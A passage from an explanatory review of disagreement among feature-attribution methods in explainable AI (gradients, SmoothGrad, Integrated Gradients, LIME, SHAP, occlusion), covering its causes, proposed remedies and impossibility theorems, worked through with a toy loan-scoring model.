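The equivalences for the gradient methods follow from the fact that the mean of a set of numbers has the smallest average squared distance to them. A linear function has one slope per feature, so the slope that best matches the model's slopes at many noisy copies of the input is their average, which is SmoothGrad's formula. For Integrated Gradients, the copies are ξ·x₀, and by the chain rule each feature contributes its value times its derivative to the change in output as ξ grows. The average of that product for ξ between 0 and 1 is the Integrated Gradients score with a baseline of zero. C-LIME matches outputs instead of slopes, but its scores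 converge to SmoothGrad's as the number of copies grows.

This classification accounts for the clearest pattern in the tabular results of Krishna and colleagues. It groups the gradient with SmoothGrad, which agreed strongly, as methods that add noise to the input. It groups Gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, which also agreed strongly, as methods that multiply the input by noise. The two pairs can disagree even on a linear model, which has no interactions or curvature. Suppose the loan score were 1.5·x₁ + 2·x₂, with the applicant still at (2, 1). The gradient and SmoothGrad both give the weights, (1.5, 2), and rank credit history first. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients both give the weights times the feature values, (3, 2), and rank income first.

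The same reasoning applies to logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve. Its slope in each feature is that feature's weight times a factor that all features share, so the gradient and SmoothGrad rank the features identically. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients also gives the same ranking as gradient × input.

For strongly curved models, the theory guarantees only that SmoothGrad approaches the gradient as the noise shrinks, and that Integrated Gradients approaches gradient × input as the path shrinks towards the input. In an image network whose derivative changes sharply between nearly identical pictures, the average slope can be far from the slope at the original picture. This may be why Krishna and colleagues found strong disagreement among gradient methods on images generally. The classification also does not explain the feature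 agreement of 0.61 between the gradient and gradient × input on news items.

Han and colleagues tested their account on a neural network with three hidden layers, which predicted life expectancy from 20 features per country and year in World Health Organization data. They explained 100 of its predictions. The gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar explanations, and LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input formed a second group. The groups may be so distinct because the network was close to linear. Its squared error on the test data was only 16 per cent lower than that of a linear regression, and for a linear model every method in the second group returns the weights times the feature values.

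DeepLIFT does not fit the framework, because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Sarpong and Commey note that one version of DeepLIFT is equivalent to Integrated Gradients for small changes in the input, but only in networks built from certain simple layers. They add that this result does not automatically extend to transformers, which may help explain why the two methods agreed closely on a BiLSTM and hardly at all on the transformer DistilBERT. The explanation is incomplete, because a BiLSTM multiplies signals together and does not strictly meet the conditions either.

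### No linear explanation fits everywhere

If methods fit the model in different neighbourhoods, one might hope to find an explanation that is accurate in all of them. Han and colleagues prove that this is impossible unless the model is itself simple. Let G be the set of allowed explanations, here linear functions, and let the distance between the model and G be the worst error of the best single member of G:

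d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over all inputs x of ℓ(f, g, x) ]

A "no free lunch" theorem states that however small the error of an explanation g* is in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d(f, G).

The proof constructs that neighbourhood from the points on a straight line between the input being explained and the input where g* fits worst. Since the line includes the worst input, the largest error on it equals the worst error of g* anywhere. This error is at least d(f, G), because g* is linear and no linear function has a worst error below that.

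In the original loan model, x₁·x₂² + 0.5·x₁, the gradient at (2, 1) gives the linear approximation 3 + 1.5·(x₁ − 2) + 4·(x₂ − 1). If credit history rises from 1 to 1.1, this approximation predicts a score of 3.4, close to the true 3.42. At the baseline (0, 0), it predicts −4, while the true score is 0. Dividing each of the Shapley values (2, 1) by its feature's distance from the baseline gives the approximation x₁ + x₂. This matches the model exactly at the baseline and at the applicant, but it predicts only 3.1 after the same rise in credit history.

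The theorem proves less than its name suggests, because the second neighbourhood may include inputs that no user cares about, and the proof does not show that two explanations of the same prediction will differ. Han and colleagues' experiment on the life-expectancy network is more informative. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, which should be little if the method correctly identifies unimportant features. The five methods of the second group did best when the features were set to zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added, so each group did best on the kind of alteration used in its own definition.

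To help users choose a method, Han and colleagues propose a test called model recovery. If the model is linear, a good explanation method should return the model's weights. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test for continuous features. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input fail it because they return the weights times the feature values. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input would pass without their final multiplication by the input.

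LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion have a further weakness on continuous features, since they check only two values of each. Suppose a model contains the term sin(x₁), the baseline is 0 and the input has x₁ = π. The term is zero at both points, so the three methods detect no effect from it, although the output rises and falls in between. Han and colleagues recommend these methods for features that can only be 0 or 1, which have no values in between. They recommend none of the eight methods for features with several discrete values.

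The test doesn't fully settle which method to use. In the linear loan model, (1.5, 2) and (3, 2) contain the same information for anyone who knows the applicant's figures. The first pair gives the points each feature adds per unit, and the second gives the total points each feature contributed. An applicant who wants to know where her score came from may prefer the second, but the test counts it as a failure. Passing the test also doesn't determine how much noise to use for a nonlinear model, the kind people most need explained. Han and colleagues let that choice depend on the context.

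### How an interaction is divided

The occlusion scores, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients scores of the loan applicant use the same baseline and the same units, so their differences must have another cause. Of the applicant's 3 points, income brings 1 on its own and credit history none. The remaining 2 are the interaction, and the methods divide them differently:

| Method | Income | Credit history | Interaction points handed out |
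|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 + 2/3 = 5/3 | 0 + 4/3 = 4/3 | 2 |

Occlusion attributes the full interaction to each feature. The Shapley value splits it equally, because each feature is added last in half of the orders. Integrated Gradients attributes twice as much to credit history as to income, because credit history is squared in the term x₁·x₂² and so accounts for twice as much of the term's growth at every point on the line from the baseline. The model and the baseline determine that the interaction is worth 2 points, but nothing in the model determines how those points should be divided between the features.

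The three methods agree when the features don't interact. Suppose the model is additive, f(x₁, x₂) = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂), and the baseline is (b₁, b₂). Removing income leaves h₂ unchanged, so occlusion attributes h₁(x₁) − h₁(b₁) to income. This change is the same whichever feature is added first, so the Shapley value is the same too. Integrated Gradients integrates the slope of h₁ from b₁ to x₁, which also gives h₁(x₁) − h₁(b₁).

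For example, if the model is 0.5·x₁ + 2·x₂², all three methods give the applicant scores of 1 and 2. Gradient × input gives 1 and 4, because it applies the steep slope at the applicant's position to the whole distance from zero. Removing interactions therefore does not make every method agree. Gradient × input agrees with the three only if the model also has no curvature, and the plain gradient measures a different quantity even then.

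Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, extend this bookkeeping to any number of features. They use a statistical technique called functional analysis of variance, which splits a model into a constant, one term per feature, one term per pair of features, and so on:

F(x) = f∅ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

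They then define three effects of a feature. The pure effect contains only the feature's own term. The full effect, which occlusion measures, adds every interaction that involves the feature. The partial effect, which is the Shapley value, adds an equal share of each interaction, such as half of a two-way interaction or a third of a three-way one. For the loan applicant, the pure effects are 1 and 0, the partial effects 2 and 1, and the full effects 3 and 2.

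The choice of effect can change whether a feature counts as positive or negative. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", which it rated as positive. The word "but" had a negative effect on its own. Its partial and full effects, which include interactions with other words, were positive because "but" had strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable". Two explanations can therefore give "but" opposite signs and both describe the model correctly.

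The decomposition does not cover counterfactual explanations. It covers LIME only partially, because LIME weights the altered copies by distance.

### What replaces a missing feature

Each term of the decomposition depends on the values that replace the absent features. In the loan model, replacing the baseline (0, 0) with an approved applicant at (3, 2) changed the main reason for the score from income to credit history. Sarpong and Commey report a more extreme case from earlier work on Integrated Gradients, in which switching from a baseline of zero to one of average values reversed the sign of most features' attributions.

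Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, examined this cause by itself. They kept the network, the images and the basic method fixed and varied only how they altered the images. Their network marks flooded areas in satellite radar images, and they trained and tested it on about 450 hand-labelled images from eleven floods. Using a form of occlusion, they replaced one patch at a time and scored each patch by how far the average probability of water fell in the rest of the area the network had marked as flooded. A positive score means that the patch supported the prediction, and a negative score means that the patch worked against it.

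One study tried five replacements for image patches: the lowest pixel value, the average value of dry land, a random value typical of the patch's surroundings, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels in shuffled order. In images with wide rivers and large stretches of water, the average value of dry land gave water positive scores and land negative ones. Shuffling the pixels reversed both signs. The lowest pixel value gave both water and land mostly positive scores, with higher scores for land.

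The methods disagree because replacing part of an image adds a signal as well as removing one. Water looks dark in radar images, so filling a patch of land with the lowest value creates a false lake. The score then measures how much the false lake affects the network rather than how much the network relied on the land. Shuffling a patch keeps its brightness but breaks up its edges, so shorelines get high scores. Filling with a random value or a borrowed patch gave maps similar to those from the average land value, probably because most pixels in the data are land.

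Patch size also mattered. Schlegel and Hänsch used squares 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, as well as irregular segments that follow the outlines in the image. The largest squares, which cover a sixteenth of an image, received higher scores because they changed more of it. A large square can also contain a narrow river and both of its banks, so it is impossible to tell which part produced the score.

To see which replacement value produced the rankings that best described the network, the researchers removed patches in ranked order and tracked how well the predicted water still matched the labels. With the rankings based on the lowest pixel value, the match changed little at first, so those rankings had probably put unimportant land first. None of the five replacement values was best for every kind of scene. This test used only 44 images in five groups, and removing patches also required a replacement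 value. The reversal of signs is firmer evidence because it does not depend on deciding which map is correct.

### Correlated features

A single baseline does not account for how features vary together. The two main alternatives account for this to different degrees. The marginal approach fills in missing features with values from other people, regardless of the remaining features. The conditional approach uses only values that are plausible given the remaining features.

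Suppose a model receives an applicant's income and monthly spending, but its score equals her income. Both inputs are measured in standard deviations from the average and are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.9. The applicant is one standard deviation above average on both. Under the marginal approach, the Shapley value of income is 1 and that of spending is 0. Under the conditional approach, the expected score given only her spending is 0.9, so the Shapley value of income is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 and that of spending is (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45, even though the model doesn't use spending.

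Fumagalli and colleagues observed the same effect in a simulation with four features, one of which had no influence on the outcome. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional approach gave all four equally high pure effects. The full effects were small because the other three could largely replace any missing feature.

The marginal approach can combine a high income with a level of spending that no one with that income has, and the model's output for such an input may mean little. The conditional approach gives credit to features that the model never uses, and it requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another. Scores of 1 and 0 better describe what the model computes, but an auditor who wants to know whether spending could serve as a stand-in for income would learn more from 0.55 and 0.45. Readers cannot tell from the name "SHAP" which approach was used, because Lundberg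 and Lee defined missing features conditionally and then treated the features as independent to compute the scores. Sarpong and Commey call a Shapley value reported without stating which approach was used "an underdetermined quantity".

The choice matters less for some models and data. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the marginal and conditional approaches agree when the features are independent. For a linear model, the marginal approach also agrees with a single baseline that sets each feature to its average.

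Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, go as far as defining disagreement by these causes. In their definition, two attributions of the same type disagree if and only if they differ because of how they replace missing features or how they handle interactions. One of their examples contains both causes:

f = 3·X₁·X₂ + X₃ + 2·X₄

X₂ and X₃ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, X₁ averages zero, and X₄ tends to be close to X₃. At X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1, the pure effect of X₁ is 0 because the positive and negative values of X₂ cancel out, but its full effect is −3. The disagreement over X₄ comes from its correlation with X₃, not from interactions. At X₄ = 1, its effect is 2 under the marginal approach and about 2.76 under the conditional approach, which accounts for a high X₄ making a high X₃ more likely.

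Herbinger and colleagues prove that if two methods replace missing features in the same way, any difference between their scores is a weighted sum of feature interactions. They use this result to look for regions of the data where the methods agree. This definition of disagreement is useful for that purpose but too narrow for explanations in practice, because it leaves out estimation errors.

### Random sampling

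Software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample, often by averaging each feature's contribution over random orders of arrival. In the loan model, credit history contributes more than income whenever income arrives first. A single random order therefore ranks credit history first half of the time, although its true Shapley value is half that of income. With ten random orders, the ranking is wrong about 5 per cent of the time, and with a hundred it is almost never wrong.

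More computation removes disagreement caused by sampling error, but not the other kinds. Krishna and colleagues used large enough samples that sampling error is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement they measured. Sampling error can matter more in everyday use, as Hwang and colleagues showed by running SHAP repeatedly. LIME carries a related risk. Han and colleagues point out that its implementations do not check the fitted line on held-out altered copies, so with few copies the line may fit chance patterns in the sample.

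### Are the explanations answers to different questions?

If the causes are mostly differences of definition, it is fair to ask whether "disagreement" is the right word. Two thermometers that show different temperatures disagree, but a thermometer and a barometer do not. Sarpong and Commey argue along these lines that a difference between two attributions is informative about the model only to the extent that both use the same baseline, path, perturbations and treatment of missing features. Otherwise, in their view, it reflects the choices and not the model. They propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

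1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare the baselines and the treatment of missing features, including whether it is marginal or conditional.
3. Estimate the approximation error of each method by comparing it with a run that uses a larger sample.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps have found no difference that could explain it.

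Much of the disagreement in the literature is between methods that measure different things. In the classification by Han and colleagues, only three of the 15 pairs of methods that Krishna and colleagues compared use the same kind of noise: the gradient with SmoothGrad, gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, and LIME with KernelSHAP. In eight of the other twelve pairs, one method measures how fast the model's output changes with a feature, and the other measures how much the feature contributed to the output. Two such methods could rank features differently even for a fully understood linear model.

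The protocol does not check how methods handle interactions between features. For the loan applicant, occlusion and the Shapley value explain the same output, use the same features and baseline, and involve no approximation, so their disagreement would count as substantive, even though it comes entirely from how they divide the interaction. A fifth check, on interactions, would catch this.

The principle behind the protocol is also too strict, because a difference between scores from two known definitions can reveal something about the model. The occlusion scores add up to 5 and the Shapley values to 3, and this difference reveals the 2-point interaction. In the income and spending example, the gap between the marginal and conditional scores shows that the model ignores one feature, even though it carries much of the same information as the other. *XALIGN* (2026), which describes a visual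 tool for comparing explanations, also argues that disagreement can provide insight into the model, but notes that users lack convenient ways to understand the differences.

The main reply to the objection that two explanations answer different questions is that this helps little if the reader doesn't know which question each explanation answers. Sarpong and Commey themselves say that users rarely see the choices behind a method, and in their reporting checklist they ask researchers to state the baseline, the treatment of missing features and the sample size, among other things. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) looks for misinterpretations that come from the choice of baseline and from the way software displays the scores. A refused applicant who receives a list of principal reasons is in a weaker position than either group of researchers,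 because the list doesn't show whom the lender compared her with.

Unstated choices can mislead experts too. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three image networks to diagnose lung diseases from chest X-rays. They measured how much the regions highlighted by an explanation method overlapped before and after the last stage of training, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. With LayerCAM, which highlights regions using gradients inside the network, InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations, with an overlap of 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With the related method Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 had the most stable explanations, at 0.69 against 0.64 for InceptionV3. The third network was last under both methods.

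Elangovan and Ting argue that anyone who claims stability has to name the method, because a developer could otherwise report whichever result looks better. They do not argue that the two methods should agree. They also ask how doctors should interpret two approved devices that make identical predictions but give contradictory reasons because their manufacturers chose different explanation methods.

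Some choices do not correspond to any question a user would ask. A lender can justify comparing an applicant with the average customer or with an approved one, because the two comparisons answer different questions. The width of LIME's weighting is harder to justify. In the loan model, changing it can move the scores anywhere between (2, 1) and (3, 2), and neither the applicant nor the bank has a reason to prefer one width. Users also have no reason to prefer filling a patch of a flood map with the lowest pixel value, a common default in image explanations.

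## Can the disagreement be removed?

An applicant who receives three accurate but different explanations still has to decide which one to act on. Researchers have therefore tried to make explanations agree by merging features, narrowing the data used for comparison, retraining the model, or combining several explanations into one.

### Grouping features that interact

The loan applicant's occlusion scores, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients scores differ only in how they divide the 2 interaction points between income and credit history. Treating the two features as one leaves nothing to divide. Suppose the bank also deducts a point for each missed payment, x₃, and the applicant has missed one:

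f = x₁·x₂² + 0.5·x₁ − x₃

Her score is now 2. All three methods give the missed payment −1 and the combined feature "income and credit history" 3.

Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove a general version of this result. Interactions between groups of features cause disagreement among explanation methods and among faithfulness metrics. Without such interactions, a single explanation is optimal on all of those metrics. Interactions within a group do not cause this disagreement. The result applies only to methods that compare the output with a baseline, so these methods can still disagree with the plain gradient.

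The website Paper Notes, which summarises machine-learning papers, describes the algorithm, called AGREED:

1. Start with each feature, or each small square of a picture, as its own group.
2. For each group, compute the squared difference between its pure effect, which leaves out interactions with other groups, and its full effect, which includes them.
3. Take the group with the largest difference and merge it with the group it interacts with most strongly. In pictures, only neighbouring patches can merge.
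4. Repeat until the total difference is small enough or the number of groups reaches a chosen target.

In the example, the pure effects of income, credit history and missed payments are 1, 0 and −1, and the full effects are 3, 2 and −1. The squared differences are 4, 4 and 0, so the algorithm merges income with credit history and stops. The computation required for the search grows with the square of the number of features and the square of the number of data points.

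Laberge and Ahmad measured both disagreement and faithfulness. On a marketing dataset, according to Paper Notes, merging groups generally reduced disagreement, even between pairs of methods that the algorithm had not compared, and three measures of unfaithfulness moved towards zero. Some of this improvement is automatic. If all features form one group, every method gives that group the whole difference from the baseline, so the methods agree perfectly but the explanation is uninformative. The test on photographs is more convincing because it compared groupings with the same average patch size. On three image networks, AGREED's patches produced less disagreement and unfaithfulness than a fixed grid or a standard segmentation algorithm.

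*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) provides separate theoretical support for scoring groups of features. The paper studies networks that produce attributions as part of their predictions. It proves that these networks cannot get their error below a certain bound if they score each feature separately, but can reach zero error if they score groups.

Grouping features makes the explanation less detailed. The applicant learns that income and credit history together brought her 3 points, but not which of them to work on. Laberge and Ahmad themselves ask in their conference slides how to interpret a group's contribution. Grouping also helped less with models made of deep decision trees, whose interactions can involve many features.

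### Dividing the data into regions

Another way to remove an interaction is to hold one of its features constant. GRANITE, the method of Herbinger and colleagues, divides the data into regions and explains each case by comparing it only with others in its region. Their toy model, introduced above, is

f = 3·X₁·X₂ + X₃ + 2·X₄

where X₂ and X₃ are each 1 or −1 and X₄ varies around X₃. Consider the case X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1, X₃ = 1 and X₄ = 1, for which the output is 0. The scores below follow from the definitions.

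| Data used for comparison | Effect | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | pure, marginal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | full, marginal | −3 | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| All | pure, conditional | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.76 |
| X₂ = −1 | pure or full, marginal | −3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| X₂ = −1 | pure, conditional | −3 | 0 | 3 | 2.76 |
| X₂ = −1 and X₃ = 1 | all three | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the data by X₂ turns the interaction into −3·X₁ in one region and 3·X₁ in the other, so the pure and full effects agree. The marginal and conditional approaches still disagree about X₃ and X₄, because each carries information about the other. After a second split by X₃, every data point in a region has the same X₃, so X₄ adds no information about it and the last disagreement disappears.

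The scores in the last row also have a different baseline. They explain why the output is 3 points below the region's average of 3, while the scores in the first row are relative to the overall average of 0. X₂ and X₃ now score zero because every case in the region has the same values for them, even though X₂ is why X₁ counts against this case. Similarly, if a lender compared an applicant only with others who have short credit histories, her credit history would score close to zero even if it was the main reason for the refusal. A notice based on such scores would also have to state which group she was compared with.

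On real data, GRANITE finds the regions with a decision tree. For each feature, it first substitutes every case's value into every other case and computes the model's output. With ten features and 1,000 cases, this takes about 10 million predictions. It then tries up to 40 thresholds per feature, makes the split that leaves the least disagreement within the two parts, and repeats the process in each part. A penalty on the number of regions removes splits that barely reduce the disagreement.

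Herbinger and colleagues tested this on hourly bicycle rentals, with ten features for time and weather. For gradient-boosted trees, using two regions left 30 per cent of the original disagreement between pure and full effects, and using up to eight left 4 per cent. Using up to eight regions left 11 per cent of the disagreement between marginal and conditional effects. One of the main splits separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon.

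These percentages partly reflect smaller scores. Cases within a region resemble one another, so their outputs differ less from the region's average, which shrinks both the scores and the gaps between methods. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) found that even randomly chosen regions reduced disagreement. They therefore compared FD-Trees, their own method and a forerunner of GRANITE, with random trees and with trees designed to minimize the scores. Across six datasets, FD-Trees reduced disagreement the most, although the trees designed to minimize the scores produced the smallest ones. Removing interactions therefore reduces disagreement in itself, not only by making the scores smaller.

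Laberge and colleagues also give a reason to expect more faithful explanations. If a model is additive within a region, the methods they studied agree there, and a sum of one term per feature describes the model exactly. However, their main experiments measured disagreement and the size of the scores but did not measure faithfulness.

Readers have to understand each region and its own list of scores, a burden that Laberge and colleagues consider necessary. GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, as between working days and holidays. In the loan model, the effect of income grows smoothly with credit history, so close agreement would require dividing credit history into many narrow bands. GRANITE can keep interactions between two features and show them as joint effects, which requires fewer regions but makes each explanation harder to read.

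### Training the model to agree

Grouping and regions leave the model unchanged. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, instead train a neural network so that two explanation methods, E₁ and E₂, agree on its predictions. Training minimises

L = (1 − λ)·(prediction loss) − λ·[ μ·s(E₁, E₂) + (1 − μ)·p(E₁, E₂) ]

Here s is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the features by absolute score, and p is the Pearson correlation between the scores. The weight λ sets how much agreement matters compared with accuracy, and μ sets the balance between the two correlations. The published formula has a plus sign before the second λ, but that term has to be subtracted for training to increase agreement.

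Neither correlation fully measures agreement. For two explanations whose scores had the same sizes but some opposite signs, the Spearman correlation was 1 and the Pearson correlation was −0.83. Schwarzschild and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.75. They chose the gradient and Integrated Gradients for E₁ and E₂ because training requires differentiable methods. Rankings are not differentiable, so they used a smooth approximation instead.

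They tested the method on three tabular datasets with six or seven features. On California house prices, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87 to 96 per cent. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the training loss, rose from 56 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance, to 79 per cent. Accuracy fell as agreement rose. It fell by less than two percentage points on a dataset of electricity prices, and on all three datasets the networks remained more accurate than a logistic regression.

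To check whether the explanations had become uninformative, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data and counted how often at least one of them appeared in the top five. This share fell from 11.8 to 9.1 per cent for LIME on the electricity data, and from 43.1 per cent to less than 1 per cent for SmoothGrad on a bank marketing dataset. Random rankings would have put at least one in the top five more than 98 per cent of the time. The explanations were not arbitrary, but the test does not show that they became more faithful. The retrained network may have relied less on the random features, in which case explanations no more accurate than before would also rank them lower.

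Consensus training also made the networks closer to linear. Networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights became similarly linear, but their explanations agreed hardly any better, so linearity alone was not enough to produce agreement. This fits the earlier finding that the gradient and Integrated Gradients can rank features differently even for a linear model.

Consensus training produces a different model, which may decide some cases differently. A bank therefore cannot use the new model's explanations to justify refusals that the old model made. Schwarzschild and colleagues treat agreement as a property that developers can adjust, and they state that more agreement does not by itself make a model more interpretable.

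### Combining the explanations

The simplest remedy is to compute several explanations and average them. Raw scores from different methods are not comparable, so the usual approach is to average each feature's rank. Of the five methods first applied to the original loan model, three rank income first and credit history second, and two rank them the other way round. Income therefore has the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6. Adding SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which both rank credit history first, changes the averages to 1.57 for income and 1.43 for credit history. The main reason given for the applicant's score has changed, even though she and the model are the same, because the average now includes more methods that measure rates of change. The average rank also measures neither a rate of change nor a share of the output.

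Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, a framework unrelated to AGREED, give more weight to methods that agree with the others:

combined ranks = Σ Aₖ·Rₖ / Σ Aₖ

Rₖ contains the ranks from method k, and Aₖ is that method's average alignment with the other methods. Alignment can be measured with any of the six metrics of Krishna and colleagues or with a new one, case alignment. Under case alignment, two methods are aligned on an applicant if the cases whose explanations are most like hers under one method also have explanations like hers under the other. This weighting penalises a method for being in the minority, even if it is the only accurate one.

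Pirie and colleagues tested the combined explanations indirectly on eight datasets, by using them as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the five most similar cases. For local explanations, weighting by case alignment did better than the plain average on six datasets, equally well on one and worse on one. But it did better than a nearest-neighbour model without feature weights on only two datasets, and worse on three. For global explanations, which describe the model as a whole, AGREE did not significantly improve on the plain average. The test measures whether the top features are useful for prediction, not whether the original model used them, so an accurate explanation of a model that relies on useless features would do badly.

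A later version weights each method by its robustness instead. Pirie (2025), in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, gradually alters the input towards another case of the same class near the boundary with a different class. A method gets more weight if its explanations change in step with the inputs. The weighted average and the plain mean had lower infidelity (a measure of how inaccurately an explanation describes the model) than the median and the single most robust explanation. The weighted average and the mean performed similarly when the methods were equally robust, as the formula implies. Pirie also measured infidelity and disagreement together on data from the oil and gas industry and concluded that less disagreement can help detect false alarms, but gave no figures.

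In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of whether combining methods improves faithfulness. They combined ten attribution methods by simple averaging and by four voting rules, such as the Borda count, which awards points by rank. They then masked the 20 highest-ranked patches of each image and measured the classifier's performance. Lower performance means that the explanation had found more important patches.

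| Performance of ResNet-18 after masking | ImageNet photographs | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single explanation | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Four voting rules, all methods | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| Four voting rules, selected methods | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.48 to 0.49 |

Averaging was worse than the best single explanation on both datasets. Voting reliably beat the best single explanation only after Xu and colleagues had selected which methods to combine. The voting rules assume that there is one true ranking and that each method's ranking differs from it by random errors, with larger errors exponentially less likely. Xu and colleagues therefore kept only the top few explanations, choosing a set whose distances from the combined ranking fitted this pattern. Even then, on ImageNet, the best single explanation beat every combination on a second measure, based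 on how many individual predictions the masking changed.

The assumption that one true ranking exists is hard to defend when the methods measure different quantities. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether it does. Averaging makes most sense for repeated runs of one method, where the differences are sampling errors around a well-defined value.

Counterfactuals can be combined without this difficulty, because each one either changes the model's decision or does not. Pirie's EnsembleMCF ranks the counterfactuals from four algorithms by how close they are to the original input, how many features they change and how much they disagree with one another. On five health and finance datasets, it improved agreement without producing counterfactuals that were further from the input or changed more features.

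### Reasons to keep some disagreement

Another way of combining explanations is to report only what they agree on. In their study of software defects, Roy and colleagues kept the top features that LIME and SHAP shared and gave the same sign. For the refused loan, this rule would keep missed payments, income and credit history, but drop debts because explanations A and B give them different signs. The applicant would not learn that her debts might have mattered, or that the two methods disagreed about them.

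Such differences can be useful. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), a survey of failures in explainable AI, cites a user study in which combining counterfactuals with feature attributions helped people understand a model, and an audit that used disagreement between attributions as a sign that a classifier was not robust. But the survey also notes that disagreement can confuse users and reduce their trust.

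Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that their method is based on the assumption that more agreement is better, and that other researchers have used disagreement to detect irregularities in models and data. They recommend showing several methods side by side to users who do not want regional explanations. In their model of bicycle rentals, whether a day was a working day ranked second in importance by full effects and fourth by Shapley values, but had no importance by pure effects. Working days therefore affect the predictions only through interactions, such as with the hour of the day, and averaging the three rankings would hide this.

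## Does agreement between methods make an explanation reliable?

Grouping features, retraining the model and combining explanations can all increase agreement between methods. But if one method's scores do not support the conclusion a reader wants to draw, identical scores from a second method may not support it either. For example, an applicant who learns that her income added 3 points to her total may conclude that a higher income would have added more. An engineer who sees a score of zero for a feature may conclude that the model ignores it.

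### Opposite models with the same scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. A method is linear if it treats the parts of an additive model separately. When f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), feature j gets the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. On an additive model, all such methods agree, because each feature's score must equal its own term at the input minus that term's average over the baseline. This difference does not show whether the function rises or falls around the applicant's value. Suppose that her income is 2, the baseline is 0, and four models convert income into points differently, with straight lines between the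 values shown:

| Model | Income 0 | Income 1.5 | Income 2 | Income 2.5 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.25 | 3 | 3.75 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 2.25 | 3 | 3.75 | −3 |

Income scores 3 in models A, B and C, but a small rise in income helps the applicant under A, makes no difference under B and hurts her under C. Models A and D give the same output for incomes from 1.5 to 2.5, but their scores have opposite signs.

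Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is possible in general. For any behaviour near the input and any score, a sufficiently rich class of models contains one that behaves that way and gets that score from every complete and linear method. Their main theorem follows from this. A user looks at the scores and decides which of two behaviours the model has, such as rising or falling. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all rising models, that she recognises one, and let sensitivity be the same for falling models. Then

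specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The scores don't guarantee that the user will do better than random guessing. Models A and C have the same score, so she has to treat them alike. If she answers "falling" with probability p, she is right about C with probability p and about A with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they do for a coin toss (½ + ½).

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the input, and some baseline values lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. Second, the model class contains functions that have either behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second assumption, but linear models do not. The proof covers the marginal version of SHAP, which most software uses, and leaves open whether the theorem holds for the conditional version.

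Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three tasks:

- Local behaviour: does the output respond to very small changes in a feature?
- Spurious features: does the output respond to a feature that it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray?
- Recourse: would raising or lowering a feature increase the output?

For the first task, the plain gradient always gives the right answer if the changes are small enough.

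SHAP, Integrated Gradients and occlusion agree on all four models in the table, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. The applicant would get a warning only from the gradient, which is −1 for model C and disagrees with the other methods. Later papers sometimes misstate this result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Sarpong and Commey cite it as a reason why methods disagree, although it applies equally when methods agree.

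### How often do the scores mislead?

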